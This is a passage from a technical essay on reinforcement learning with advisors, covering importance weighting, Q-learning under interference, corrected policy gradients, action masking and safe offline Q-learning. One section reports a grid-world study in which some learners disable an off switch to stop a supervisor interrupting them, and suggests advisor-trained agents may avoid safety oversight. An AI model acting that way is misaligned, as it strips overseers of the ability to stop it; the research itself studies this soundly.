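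For the fresh learner, $Z$ is 1/3, so an attempt at walking slowly counts 0.37 times and an attempt at walking fast counts 3.33 times, which restores the balance between the two. But if the advisor gave walking fast a probability of 0.001, a fast attempt would occur about once in a thousand attempts and count 333 times. The learner would make hundreds of small updates and then a very large one based on a single attempt.

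The formula divides by zero for the jump. The program never has to compute this weight because the agent never jumps, but this also means that the data doesn't include the result of a jump, and no weighting can supply it. The weighted data therefore gives the fresh learner an expected reward of $\tfrac13(1) + \tfrac13(3) \approx 1.3$, whereas the true figure is -15.3.

Long episodes make the variance much larger, because the weight for an episode is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose the learner would choose each of two actions half the time, but the executed policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The weight at each step is then either 0.56 or 5. The product still averages 1, but after ten steps its variance is about 27,000.

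Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, examined whether language-model training can avoid these products. In that setting, an episode is a whole answer and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. They proved that, for a broad class of updates that maximise reward alone, the whole-episode weight is necessary for an update to leave the best policy unchanged once the learner has reached it.

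Their alternative is to penalize departures from a reference policy. Suppose the reference on the ledge is the advisor, and the penalty for choosing action $a$ is $\beta \log(\pi_L(a)/\pi_A(a))$. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_A(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the agent walks slowly 55% of the time and fast 45%. At this policy, reward minus penalty is 1.49 for both actions. If the learner subtracts 1.49 before each update, the update is zero whichever action the agent took, so it no longer matters who chose the action. But the penalty permanently ties the learner to the advisor, and the learner averages a reward of 1.9 per attempt instead of 3. A smaller $\beta$ would narrow this gap.

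### Why Q-learning can use the same data

Q-learning needs no weights. After action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$$

The reward and the next state depend on the agent's action, not on who chose it, and the maximum doesn't depend on what the agent does next. On the ledge with soft advice, the agent learns from nine attempts in ten that walking slowly earns 1, and from the tenth that walking fast earns 3. The advisor affects how often each estimate improves, but not the value it approaches.

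Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved a general version of this for learners that store a separate value for every state and action. Even if something else alters the agent's actions, Q-learning converges to the values it would have reached without interference, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They warn that occasional random actions no longer guarantee this, because those may be altered too. An agent directed to walk slowly never tries walking fast in that state, and an agent barred from jumping never tries jumping. In both cases, the estimate for the untried action stays at its initial value, which can cause problems when later updates rely on it.

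### Differentiating the combined policy

In the Actor-Advisor paper, Plisnier and colleagues kept the policy gradient but changed the policy that it differentiates. Since the agent draws its actions from the executed policy, they made that policy the output of the network. The trainable layers take only the state as input, and the network then multiplies their output by the advice.

With softmax scores, the probability of the action taken is

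$$\log \pi(a) = z_a + \log \pi_A(a) - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}\,\pi_A(b)$$

The advisor's term is a constant, so differentiating with respect to $z_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[a=k] - \frac{e^{z_k}\,\pi_A(k)}{\sum_b e^{z_b}\,\pi_A(b)} = \mathbf{1}[a=k] - \pi(k)$$

This gradient has the same form as the ordinary one, with the executed policy in place of the learner's. Under a directive, the forced action has $\pi(a) = 1$ and the others have 0, so the gradient is $1-1=0$ for the forced action and $0-0=0$ for the rest, and the learner doesn't change. Under uniform advice, the executed policy equals the learner's, so the update is the ordinary one.

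The following table gives the fresh learner's average score changes on the ledge, before multiplying by the step size.

| Update | Slow | Fast | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner acting alone | +5.44 | +6.11 | -11.56 |
| Plain update, directive to walk slowly | +0.67 | -0.33 | -0.33 |
| Plain update, soft advice | +0.50 | -0.10 | -0.40 |
| Weighted update, soft advice | -0.11 | +0.56 | -0.44 |
| Corrected update, directive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
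| Corrected update, soft advice | -0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |

With soft advice, the corrected update raises the score for fast and lowers the score for slow, because the executed policy averages 1.2 and walking fast beats that. Plisnier and colleagues worked out only the directive and uniform cases. For other advice they relied on experiments, which suggested that the learner still reaches a good policy, though the advice may change how it gets there. In every case, however, the update is a true policy gradient for the executed policy, so it improves what the agent does with the advisor present but may not improve what the learner does alone.

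Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved this for masks in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A mask is an advisor that gives 1 to the legal moves in a game and 0 to the illegal ones. In their example, four actions have equal scores, the agent takes the first and the return is 1. The plain gradient is 0.75 for the first action and -0.25 for each of the others. When the third action is masked, the corrected gradient is 0.67 for the first action, 0 for the third and -0.33 for each of the other two.

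### How much the correction matters

Plisnier and colleagues tested the corrected gradient on the table task. Besides the backup policy that guarded the edges, the robot had a second advisor, a simple heuristic. When the robot was near the charging station but facing the wrong way, the heuristic took over and turned it until it docked. Both advisors gave directives when they intervened, and the advice was neutral the rest of the time.

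With advice of this kind, the correction amounts to skipping the update at every step where an advisor intervened. The learner still adjusts its own earlier choices, using returns that include what happened during the intervention. Plisnier and colleagues compared this corrected learner with a plain one that had the same advisors but updated at every step as though it had chosen the action itself. The corrected learner outperformed the plain one, and an unaided learner made slow progress. The experiment supports the correction but doesn't separate the benefit of the backup policy from that of the heuristic, and they did not report how the robot behaved with both switched off.

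Huang and Ontañón compared the two updates in a small strategy game where the agent earns points for harvesting resources. The mask limited which units the agent could command and attack. On a 24-by-24 map, the corrected learner solved the task after 18% of the training steps and the plain learner after 49%. They ended with similar scores, 40 and 38.5. On a 4-by-4 map, their speeds differed little (9% and 12%). *Gym-$\mu$RTS* (2021) repeated the comparison on the full game, and the corrected update was clearly better.

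These plain learners did much better than the ledge example would suggest. One likely reason is that they used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy and subtracts a baseline from the return. The baseline estimates the average return from the current state. If it equals the executed policy's average, the plain and corrected updates are equal on average. On the ledge with soft advice, subtracting a baseline of 1.2 from each reward turns the plain changes of +0.50, -0.10 and -0.40 into -0.18, +0.18 and 0. A learned baseline is never exact, and individual updates still differ, so some error and extra noise remain.

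However, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) report in a footnote to *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* that PPO diverged in their tests at "the slightest amount of off-policy directives", but they give no data. Directives and masks may well have different effects, because a directive can force an action that the learner would almost never choose, whereas the game's mask only removes illegal options. The masking results show that PPO does not always fail when something else restricts its actions. The correction takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

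### A critic as the advisor

The corrected gradient also let Plisnier and colleagues combine Q-learning with policy-gradient learning in the Actor-Advisor paper. Their advisor was a Double DQN critic, a neural-network form of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation of values. The critic kept learning, training every 16 steps on 512 of the last 20,000 experiences. A softmax converted its values into advice that strongly favoured high-valued actions but ruled none out. The policy-gradient learner updated once every 16 episodes, using the returns the agent had actually received.

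A standard policy-gradient learner with a critic uses the critic's values in its update, so errors in those values distort what it learns. Here the critic affects only which actions the agent tries, and the learner can correct the critic's mistakes by observing real returns. The critic can reuse old experience because Q-learning doesn't depend on which policy chose the actions.

The researchers tested the combination on the table and on Five Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by narrow doors, and averaged the results over eight runs. The combination needed far less experience than the established methods PPO, A3C and ACER. It was about as efficient as the Double DQN critic acting alone, but had an advantage early in training. The researchers report p-values for that early advantage of $1.9 \times 10^{-16}$ on the table and $3.6 \times 10^{-26}$ in the rooms. These values are much too small, because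 each test treated 320 points (40 consecutive episodes from each of eight runs) as independent, although episodes from the same run are closely related.

### When the advisor is gone

The corrected gradient for a barred action is always zero, so training never lowers its score. Suppose the advisor bars the jump and is neutral about the rest, and all three scores start at 0. Training might move slow to -2 and fast to 2, while jump stays at 0. With the advisor, the agent walks fast 98% of the time and averages 2.96. If somebody then removes the advisor, the agent jumps with probability

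$$\frac{e^0}{e^{-2} + e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.12$$

and its average drops to about -3.2. Longer training reduces the risk only indirectly, by raising the score of another action. At scores of -4, 4 and 0, the probability of jumping would be about 2%. If walking slowly and walking fast earned the same, neither score would have any reason to rise, and the agent would still jump about a third of the time.

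In a neural network, the barred action's score can change because all states share the same parameters, so training in one state affects others. But nothing guides these changes towards safety. Huang and Ontañón measured the result by removing the mask from trained agents. The agents scored 40 on maps of every size with the mask, but without it they scored 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the unmasked agent sent about 150 commands per game, out of at most 200, to units it couldn't use. An illegal command in this game only wastes a turn, but the same failure on the ledge would make the agent jump.

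Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, propose that the network should also learn to predict the mask. During training, the true mask restricts the agent's actions and is the target for the prediction. After training, the predicted mask replaces it. In tests on complex video-game environments, agents scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true mask. The same approach could train a network to predict which actions a frozen advisor bars. However, the predictions would contain errors, and one missed hazard may matter more than a small drop in average score.

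Letting the learner discover bad actions for itself has another drawback besides the harm those actions do. Zabounidis and colleagues show that a network that learns to avoid an action in many states may also avoid it in an unfamiliar state where it is needed. For example, an agent that has tried to descend in a long corridor without stairs may have almost stopped trying by the time it reaches a staircase. Under the conditions of their proof, the probability of the action shrinks exponentially during training. Masking the action during training prevents this, so masking it and separately learning when it is allowed may work better than penalties alone.

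### When the advisor gives a wrong order

An advisor's mistakes can also affect decisions in earlier states. Plisnier and colleagues (2018) considered an agent that can stop and collect 1 point or continue to a second state for no reward. In the second state, one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The best plan is to continue and collect 10, but a faulty directive always forces the losing action.

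Without discounting, Q-learning values continuing at the best available next value:

$$Q(\text{continue}) = 0 + \max(10, -10) = 10$$

This is more than the 1 point for stopping, so the agent continues and loses 10 every time. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, which the directive has fixed, so it values continuing at $0 + (-10) = -10$ and learns to stop. Policy gradient also learns to stop, because continuing always produces a return of -10. The corrected gradient is zero in the second state, but the learner still chooses in the first state, and its returns there include the effect of the directive.

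The example works only if Q-learning has discovered the action worth 10. If the directive has been in force from the start, the agent has never tried that action. With an initial estimate of 0, Q-learning then values continuing at $\max(0,-10) = 0$ and correctly stops. It fails only if the initial estimates are optimistic or the directive sometimes lapses. If the directive applies 95% of the time and the agent otherwise earns 10, continuing is worth $0.95(-10) + 0.05(10) = -9$, but Q-learning still values it at 10.

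Which method is right depends on whether the advisor stays after training. The table shows what each learned decision earns.

| Learned decision | Advisor stays | Advisor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (Q-learning) | -10 | 10 |
| Stop (SARSA or policy gradient) | 1 | 1 |

The learner should plan around the advisor's errors if the advisor is permanent, because those errors are then part of the agent's environment. If the advisor only supervises training, a learner that plans around its errors will miss opportunities after training ends.

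Whether learning is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine which behaviour results. Langlois and Everitt analysed a version of SARSA that draws the next action in its update from the learner's own policy, even if the agent actually takes a different action. This version is on-policy with respect to the learner, but it ignores interference just as Q-learning does. They tested it alongside Q-learning, ordinary SARSA and an evolution strategy (a method that tries variations of a policy and keeps those that earn more) in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but then made many of its actions random.

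Q-learning and the modified SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A learner that accounts for interference will avoid it whether it comes from a faulty actuator or a sensible supervisor. The corrected policy gradient maximises the executed policy's return, so it should behave like ordinary SARSA and the evolution strategy, and an agent trained with it may avoid states where a safety advisor would slow it down.

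Designers who use Q-learning can choose between these behaviours by choosing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores the override if the program records the action the agent executed, but treats it as part of the environment's response if the program records the action the learner requested. In the two-state example, requesting the winning action would then lead to a loss of 10, and Q-learning would learn to stop. Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the requested action for the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on the state and the learner's choice there, which is true of a frozen advisor.

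### Ignoring bad suggestions

Plisnier and colleagues also argued in 2018 that policy gradient is better at overcoming bad soft advice. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns nothing, but the advisor gives the useless action 0.99. A Q-learning or SARSA agent that explores at random keeps some probability, $\epsilon$, on the useless action. After multiplication, the agent takes that action with probability

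$$\frac{0.99\,\epsilon}{0.01(1-\epsilon) + 0.99\,\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1%, this is exactly one half, and at 0.1% it is about 9%. A policy-gradient learner can keep concentrating its policy until the advice has almost no effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, since a designer can reduce $\epsilon$ to zero during training. Policy gradient also needs time to overcome such confident advice, because the agent rarely tries the good action at first.

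The 2018 experiment tested directives in a 29-by-27 version of Five Rooms. The agent chose among five routines, four that each led to a different door and one that led to the goal. Reaching the goal earned 100 and each step cost 0.1, so the best route of 54 steps earned 94.6. A program stood in for a human teacher and told the agent which routine to use. For comparison, another learner was penalized 5 points when it chose the wrong routine.

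When the teacher intervened at 5% of decisions, or about 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes, the agent that received directives earned more, starting early in training. Penalties had no detectable effect at first (p = 0.42) and only a slight one by the end. Some of the advantage of directives is automatic, because a correct directive improves the current episode even if the agent learns nothing from it.

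In a second test, the teacher gave a directive at each of the first 700 decisions, then stopped. This agent eventually did slightly better than one that had received 10,000 penalties. Plisnier and colleagues took this as evidence that advice requires much less human effort. But the gradient under a directive is zero, so if the program followed their formula, the agent could only have learned after the teacher stopped. The result may be better evidence that heavy penalties impair learning than that directives teach the agent.

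### Guidance for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied importance weights to language models that learn from outside guidance. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, using seven of the model's own attempts and one solution from a stronger model for each problem. The correct weight for each token in the stronger model's solution is the learner's probability divided by the stronger model's. They set the stronger model's probability to 1, partly because the two models may split text into different tokens. The weight then equals the learner's own probability, so tokens that the learner finds unlikely hardly affect its training, even though they may be the most useful for it to learn.

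To counter this, Yan and colleagues replaced the weight $x$ with $x/(x+0.1)$, which makes the update for a token with 1% probability about eight times larger. They call this "policy shaping", but it changes how the model learns from a token without restricting which tokens it tries. Their method beat earlier ones by an average of 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is closer to an advisor. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, the model tries again with a hint. The hint changes the model's token probabilities, but the goal is to solve such problems without hints. The method therefore weights each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. A token with a probability of 0.03 without the hint and 0.6 with it gets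 a weight of 0.05. The method improved average results on mathematics benchmarks by up to 4%.

Weighting each token separately avoids the exploding product but introduces some bias. Each weight corrects for the hint's influence on the choice of that token, but not for its influence on the text before it. Correcting for both would require the whole-episode weight, which Cao and colleagues consider impractical for language models because of its variance. The gains on benchmarks suggest that this bias can be tolerable when the guidance is good.

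In these experiments, the guidance helped models find correct answers, and a failed attempt at a mathematics problem wasted only computing time. A safety advisor must instead keep certain actions out of the data. With per-token weights, the learner would learn as little about the jump as it does with the older methods.

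## Valuing actions the agent has never tried

Q-learning can learn from actions that an advisor chose, but it needs a value for every action, including those the advisor bars. The agent never takes a barred action, so no data corrects the critic's initial estimate for it. On the original ledge this does no harm. A critic that starts every estimate at 0 learns that walking slowly earns 1 and walking fast earns 3. Its estimate of 0 for jumping is far too high, but walking fast still has the highest estimate.

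Now suppose that every attempt costs energy, so that walking slowly earns -3 and walking fast earns -1.

| Action | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| slow | -3 | -3 |
| fast | -1 | -1 |
| jump | -50 | 0 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value now prefers to jump. Without an advisor, it would jump once, lose 50 and lower its estimate. The advisor prevents the fall but also this correction, so the incorrect estimate of 0 can last throughout training.

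### How one guess distorts other estimates

The error also spreads to earlier states, because Q-learning updates each estimate using its estimates for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. Suppose the robot first reaches a junction, where it can walk to the ledge for free or take a ramp that costs 0.5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, Q-learning values the ledge route at

$$0 + \max(-3, -1, 0) = 0$$

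and the ramp at -0.5. It therefore chooses the ledge, where the advisor bars the jump and the robot has to pay at least 1. More experience doesn't help, because every update at the junction uses the same false 0.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent has learned the best route from recorded data, but an unrecorded state off that route has a high initial value. When the agent explores and reaches that state, bootstrapping passes the high value back to the action that led there, and the agent abandons the best route. The agent eventually tries the overrated action and corrects the error, but it could not do so if an advisor barred that action.

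Researchers have studied this problem most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. A neural network outputs a value for every action, even one that never appears in its data. If that value is too high, it distorts both the critic's updates and the policy that follows the critic, a problem called extrapolation error. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, trace this diagnosis to two earlier methods, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and BEAR.

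BCQ learns a model of the recorded behaviour and considers only actions that the model would produce. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) considers all actions but lowers the estimated values of those outside the data. On the ledge with costs, BCQ would compare only the two walking speeds, while CQL would have to lower the estimated value of jumping to below -1. Neither method alone makes an agent safe, because the recorded data may contain dangerous actions, as Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*.

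### Taking the maximum over allowed actions

The simplest fix with a frozen advisor is to leave barred actions out of the maximum:

$$r + \gamma \max_{b\,:\,\pi_A(b \mid s') > 0} Q(s', b)$$

The ledge route is then worth $\max(-3,-1) = -1$, and the robot correctly takes the ramp. BCQ has to estimate from data which actions are allowed, but a program can look up the advisor's probabilities. The learner must apply the same restriction when it chooses an action, or it will still prefer the jump.

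With this change, Q-learning also accounts for a permanent advisor's mistakes. In the earlier example of a directive that always forced a loss of 10, the restricted maximum includes only the forced action, so continuing is worth -10 and the agent stops, as it did with SARSA.

The restriction removes only actions that the advisor gives a probability of exactly zero. If the advisor gives an action a probability of 0.001, the maximum still includes it, although the agent may visit the state hundreds of times before trying it. A Gaussian advisor allows every action, so the restriction has no effect. A designer could exclude actions with probabilities below a small threshold, but the agent would then lose any good actions among them.

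InAC, an offline algorithm that Wang and colleagues tested, applies the same kind of restriction to the policy. Its target policy is a softmax over the Q-values of actions that the recorded behaviour could produce, and all other actions get zero probability. With the original rewards and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of slow, fast and jump would be 0.12, 0.88 and 0. The advisor's preference for walking slowly has no influence, as when policy intersection uses advice of 1, 1 and 0.

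### A target that includes the advisor's preferences

Safe-Support Q-Learning also uses the advisor's preferences among the allowed actions. The advisor, which Lim and colleagues call the behaviour policy, chooses every action while the critic trains. It has to stay in safe states and act randomly enough to explore them, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. The learner derives its own policy from the critic after training.

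The critic values the next state by the best trade-off between Q-values and closeness to the advisor:

$$\max_\pi \left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_A(a)}\right]$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ departs from the advisor and is zero only when the two are the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized.

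To find the maximum, give each action a weight $w(a) = \pi_A(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ and let $W$ be the sum of the weights. Substituting $Q(a) = \lambda \ln\big(w(a)/\pi_A(a)\big)$ turns the bracket into

$$-\lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{w(a)} = \lambda \ln W - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, w/W\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is $\lambda \ln W$, and the policy $\pi = w/W$ reaches it. The critic's target and the resulting policy are therefore

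$$r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_b \pi_A(b \mid s')\,e^{Q(s',b)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_A(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The policy on the right is exactly the policy intersection of the advisor and a softmax over the critic's values. This gives a second argument for multiplying the probabilities, which doesn't assume that the learner and the advisor have independent evidence. The product is the policy that maximizes return minus a penalty for departing from the advisor. In tasks with several steps, this holds only if the critic was trained with the target above. Multiplying the advisor's probabilities by a softmax over ordinary Q-values gives a policy of the same form but with different probabilities.

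On the original ledge, $\lambda = 1$ gives the same policy as the previous section's penalty for departing from a reference policy. The table below shows how the result changes with $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Slow | Fast | Jump | Average reward | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 | 2.72 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
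| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the value approaches 3, the highest reward among the allowed actions, so the restricted maximum is a limiting case of this target. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy approaches the advisor's and the value approaches 1.2. The probability of jumping is zero in every row, whatever value the critic estimates for it.

### Experiments on a frozen lake and a balancing pole

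Lim and colleagues tested their method on two small standard tasks, averaging over five runs. In one, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid with holes, earning a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. One advisor was a hand-written policy that gave zero probability to actions leading into holes, and another was a policy fitted to recorded safe trajectories. Ordinary Q-learning and the new method both trained on data from these advisors, and both ended up succeeding more often than the advisor. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs.

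This isn't a hard test of the problem with untried actions. The critics left the values of those actions at 0, which is the true value of falling into a hole and the lowest value any action can have in this game. The initial guess was therefore correct and harmless. A version with a penalty for each step would have tested the method better.

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. The researchers counted angles beyond 9 degrees as unsafe, and the episode ended if the angle passed 12 degrees. One kind of advisor imitated a standard feedback controller, while the other was fitted to safe recordings of that controller. The comparison methods were DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), BCQ, CQL and IQL, along with BEAR and TD3+BC when the force on the cart was continuous.

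When the agent could only push left or right, the new method reached the best possible score with either kind of advisor, while most other methods failed or were unstable. With a continuous force, it learned steadily from the controller-based advisors. But it scored poorly when it had to estimate a continuous advisor from recordings, and its Q-values no longer matched the returns the agent received. Some other methods did better there because they could go beyond the recorded actions. Lim and colleagues blame the poor scores on errors in the estimated advisor. This weakness is serious because recordings may be all that is available for a complicated machine.

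They also compared the safety of trained policies with similar scores. In most score ranges, their method kept the pole closer to vertical than the others did, and it had the smallest maximum angle at a score of 500 in all six settings. Training only on safe data therefore reduced unsafe behaviour in the final policy, but the pole still exceeded the 9-degree limit in some episodes.

### Smoothing can bring a barred action back

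The policy that Lim and colleagues actually compute differs slightly from the one above. A KL divergence is infinite if $\pi$ gives some probability to an action that the advisor bars. To avoid this, they mix a little of the uniform policy into the advisor's:

$$\tilde\pi_A(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_A(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The paper says smoothing does not affect safety because the original advisor collects the data and the smoothed advisor is used only in calculations. This is true during data collection, but the smoothed probabilities also enter the formula for the final policy.

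On the ledge with costs, $\eta = 0.03$ changes the advisor's probabilities from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.883, 0.107 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$ and the untried jump still at 0, the weights are

$$0.883\,e^{-3} \approx 0.044, \qquad 0.107\,e^{-1} \approx 0.039, \qquad 0.01\,e^{0} = 0.01$$

After rescaling, the final policy jumps with about 11% probability, although the agent never jumped during training. A smaller $\lambda$ makes this worse because it gives the critic's false estimate more influence. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the probability is about 38%, and at 0.1 the agent jumps almost every time. The paper gives no values for $\eta$ or $\lambda$, so readers can't tell how large this effect was in the experiments.

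The smoothing is unnecessary with a list of actions. If the maximum includes only policies that stay within the advisor's support, the KL divergence is finite and the derivation still works. A barred action then contributes zero to the sum and has zero probability in the final policy.

For continuous actions, Lim and colleagues fit a Gaussian policy that balances high Q-values against closeness to the advisor. A Gaussian policy can't rule out any action, so this version needs a separate check or a cut-off before anyone uses it on a dangerous machine. They also fit the policy at states drawn from another Gaussian, and the critic may have no data at those states.

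### Sixteen advisors for an air compressor

The 2023 air-compressor study shows the effect an unreliable critic can have when the learner and its advisors act together. Plisnier and colleagues simulated three motor-driven compressors that fill a tank while customers draw air from it. Each episode lasted 250 steps of one simulated minute. The agent saw the last five pressure readings and the last three speeds of each motor, but not the demand for air, which followed a new pattern in every episode.

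The agent had to hold the pressure between 3 and 5 bars while using little energy. Its reward was the negative of the energy used, in kilojoules. Starting a stopped motor carried an extra penalty equal to a minute at full power, or 120 kilojoules for a 2,000-watt motor. Letting the pressure fall below 3 bars also lowered the reward, because it triggered the full-speed backup policy.

The researchers created a different machine for each of the 16 advisors by changing the tank's size and randomly raising the compressors' parameters by up to half. The advisors and the new learner all trained with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values while keeping its choices as random as possible.

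Policy intersection did better than loading an old policy into the new machine and continuing to train it, whether the learner had one advisor or many. Sixteen advisors worked better than one or four, especially early on. The differences shrank later, and every group reached about the same level of performance. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. More advisors may help because they try more varied actions and so give the critic more to compare, but the study didn't test this.

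The performance of all the learners that used policy intersection dropped sharply a few episodes after training began, while that of the loaded policies did not. Plisnier and colleagues explain that the advisors choose good actions from the start, so the critic's early data contains almost no bad ones. The critic then gives all actions similarly high values. Small random differences between these estimates lead the learner to concentrate on one action, which may be poor, and it takes some time to discover the mistake.

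The advisors couldn't prevent this because the sampling method for continuous actions only lets them choose among actions the learner proposes. Once the learner proposes a narrow range of poor actions, even a good advisor has to pick one of them. The rewards may also have contributed. They were never positive, so a new critic with estimates near zero would overvalue untried actions, as on the ledge with costs.

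### Starting from a good policy

A similar dip occurs when a learner starts from a copy of a good policy, which researchers call a warm start. Wexler and colleagues studied it on four simulated walking robots with TD3, another off-policy algorithm. They gave a new agent a copy of a trained policy and an untrained critic, and trained only the critic for the first 50,000 steps. When the policy also began to train, its performance collapsed in most runs and took about 500,000 steps to recover. Learning from scratch took longer, about a million steps.

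To find the cause, they compared the critic's value for the policy's own action with its values for slightly altered versions of that action. For a policy that scored about 10,000 on the HalfCheetah running robot, the new critic ranked the policy's action at the 52nd percentile on average, so it rated almost half of the altered actions higher despite having little or no data on them. The original critic, which had also trained on the policy's earlier mistakes, ranked the same action at the 95th percentile. Loading the original critic made the drop smaller. This supports Plisnier and colleagues' explanation for the compressors, that a critic trained only on good actions doesn't learn what makes them good.

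The drop was often larger for better policies. Wexler and colleagues attribute this to the critic's larger values, which produce larger updates. Once an update moved the robot into unfamiliar states, the critic had no data to guide it back. On-policy methods such as PPO did not collapse in this way, but they reached lower final scores.

Their remedy weights the critic by how well it distinguishes the policy's actions from altered ones. At the 50th percentile, where it can't distinguish them, the learner mostly imitates the original policy. As the percentile rises towards 100, the weight on the critic rises to 1. For example, a weight that starts at 0.0001 reaches 0.01 at the 75th percentile. The method also removes any part of the imitation step that would lower the estimated value. The results on HalfCheetah follow.

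| Starting policy's score | Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | TD3 from scratch | -577 | 7,479 | 11,171 |
| About 4,000 | Plain warm start | -589 | 7,180 | 9,626 |
| About 4,000 | Confidence-based | 2,690 | 6,194 | 8,521 |
| About 10,000 | Plain warm start | -1,084 | 8,865 | 11,381 |
| About 10,000 | Confidence-based | 7,393 | 10,169 | 10,875 |

With the better starting policy, the confidence-based method reached a slightly lower highest score and avoided most of the drop, though its score still fell by about a quarter. With the weaker policy, its highest score was reduced more because the learner spent longer imitating a policy it could have surpassed. Smaller training steps also reduced the drop but slowed learning.

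### Collecting data with the frozen policy first

More recent remedies let the frozen policy act alone for a while before the learner takes over. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied agents that had trained on recorded data and then kept learning in the environment without that data. In some of these agents, conservative training had caused the opposite error, giving unfamiliar actions very low values. Bootstrapping then spread those values until the agent lost its earlier skill. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of two standard methods fell to almost zero and did not recover.

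Zhou and colleagues first collected 5,000 steps with the frozen policy, then trained the policy and critic on both these steps and later ones. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. Without the initial steps, performance was worse or much less consistent. On a real robot arm that inserted a peg, the method raised the number of successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the initial data.

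Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a setup closer to a frozen advisor. The frozen policy proposes an action, and the learner adds a small correction, often scaled down to a tenth. On simulated robot tasks, starting with 20,000 steps from the frozen policy kept the critic's estimates accurate. Without those steps, the estimates diverged and the learner failed completely on the hardest task, another peg insertion. Adding more exploration to the initial data didn't help.

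Initial data can't be enough on its own, since Wexler and colleagues collected ten times as much as Zhou and colleagues and their agents still collapsed. The later methods had other protections. Zhou and colleagues usually kept the pre-trained critic and used ten critics together to limit overestimation, while Ma and colleagues kept the learner close to the frozen policy, where the critic had data. Neither the initial data nor these protections correct the value of a barred action. On the ledge with costs, the critic would still value jumping at 0 even after the advisor collected 20,000 attempts, so it would still need the restricted maximum.

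Ma and colleagues found that training the critic on its own first didn't help and often slowed learning. They used Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus for random behaviour that becomes a large penalty when a policy is almost deterministic. Their learner started with corrections close to zero and almost no randomness, so this penalty outweighed the task's rewards and pushed the critic's values far below the true returns. *Policy Decorator* (2024) reports a related failure in which the weight on the bonus and the critic's errors both exploded.

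Training a critic to reproduce an advisor's choices can fail too. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) tested this with deliberately flawed advice in a simulated task involving keys, doors and boxes. Most agents' returns started high, then fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps before recovering. With an alternative whose critic initially rated all actions equally, returns started near zero but rose without collapsing. On most versions with one flawed skill, they reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

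Another approach hands control to the learner gradually. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a frozen policy controls the first part of each episode and the learner controls the rest. At first the learner acts only near the end, where a mistake has less time to cause trouble, and its share grows as training continues. Wang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the drop but required tuning the handover speed for each task. They give hospital heating as an example of a system where trying different speeds would be unacceptable.

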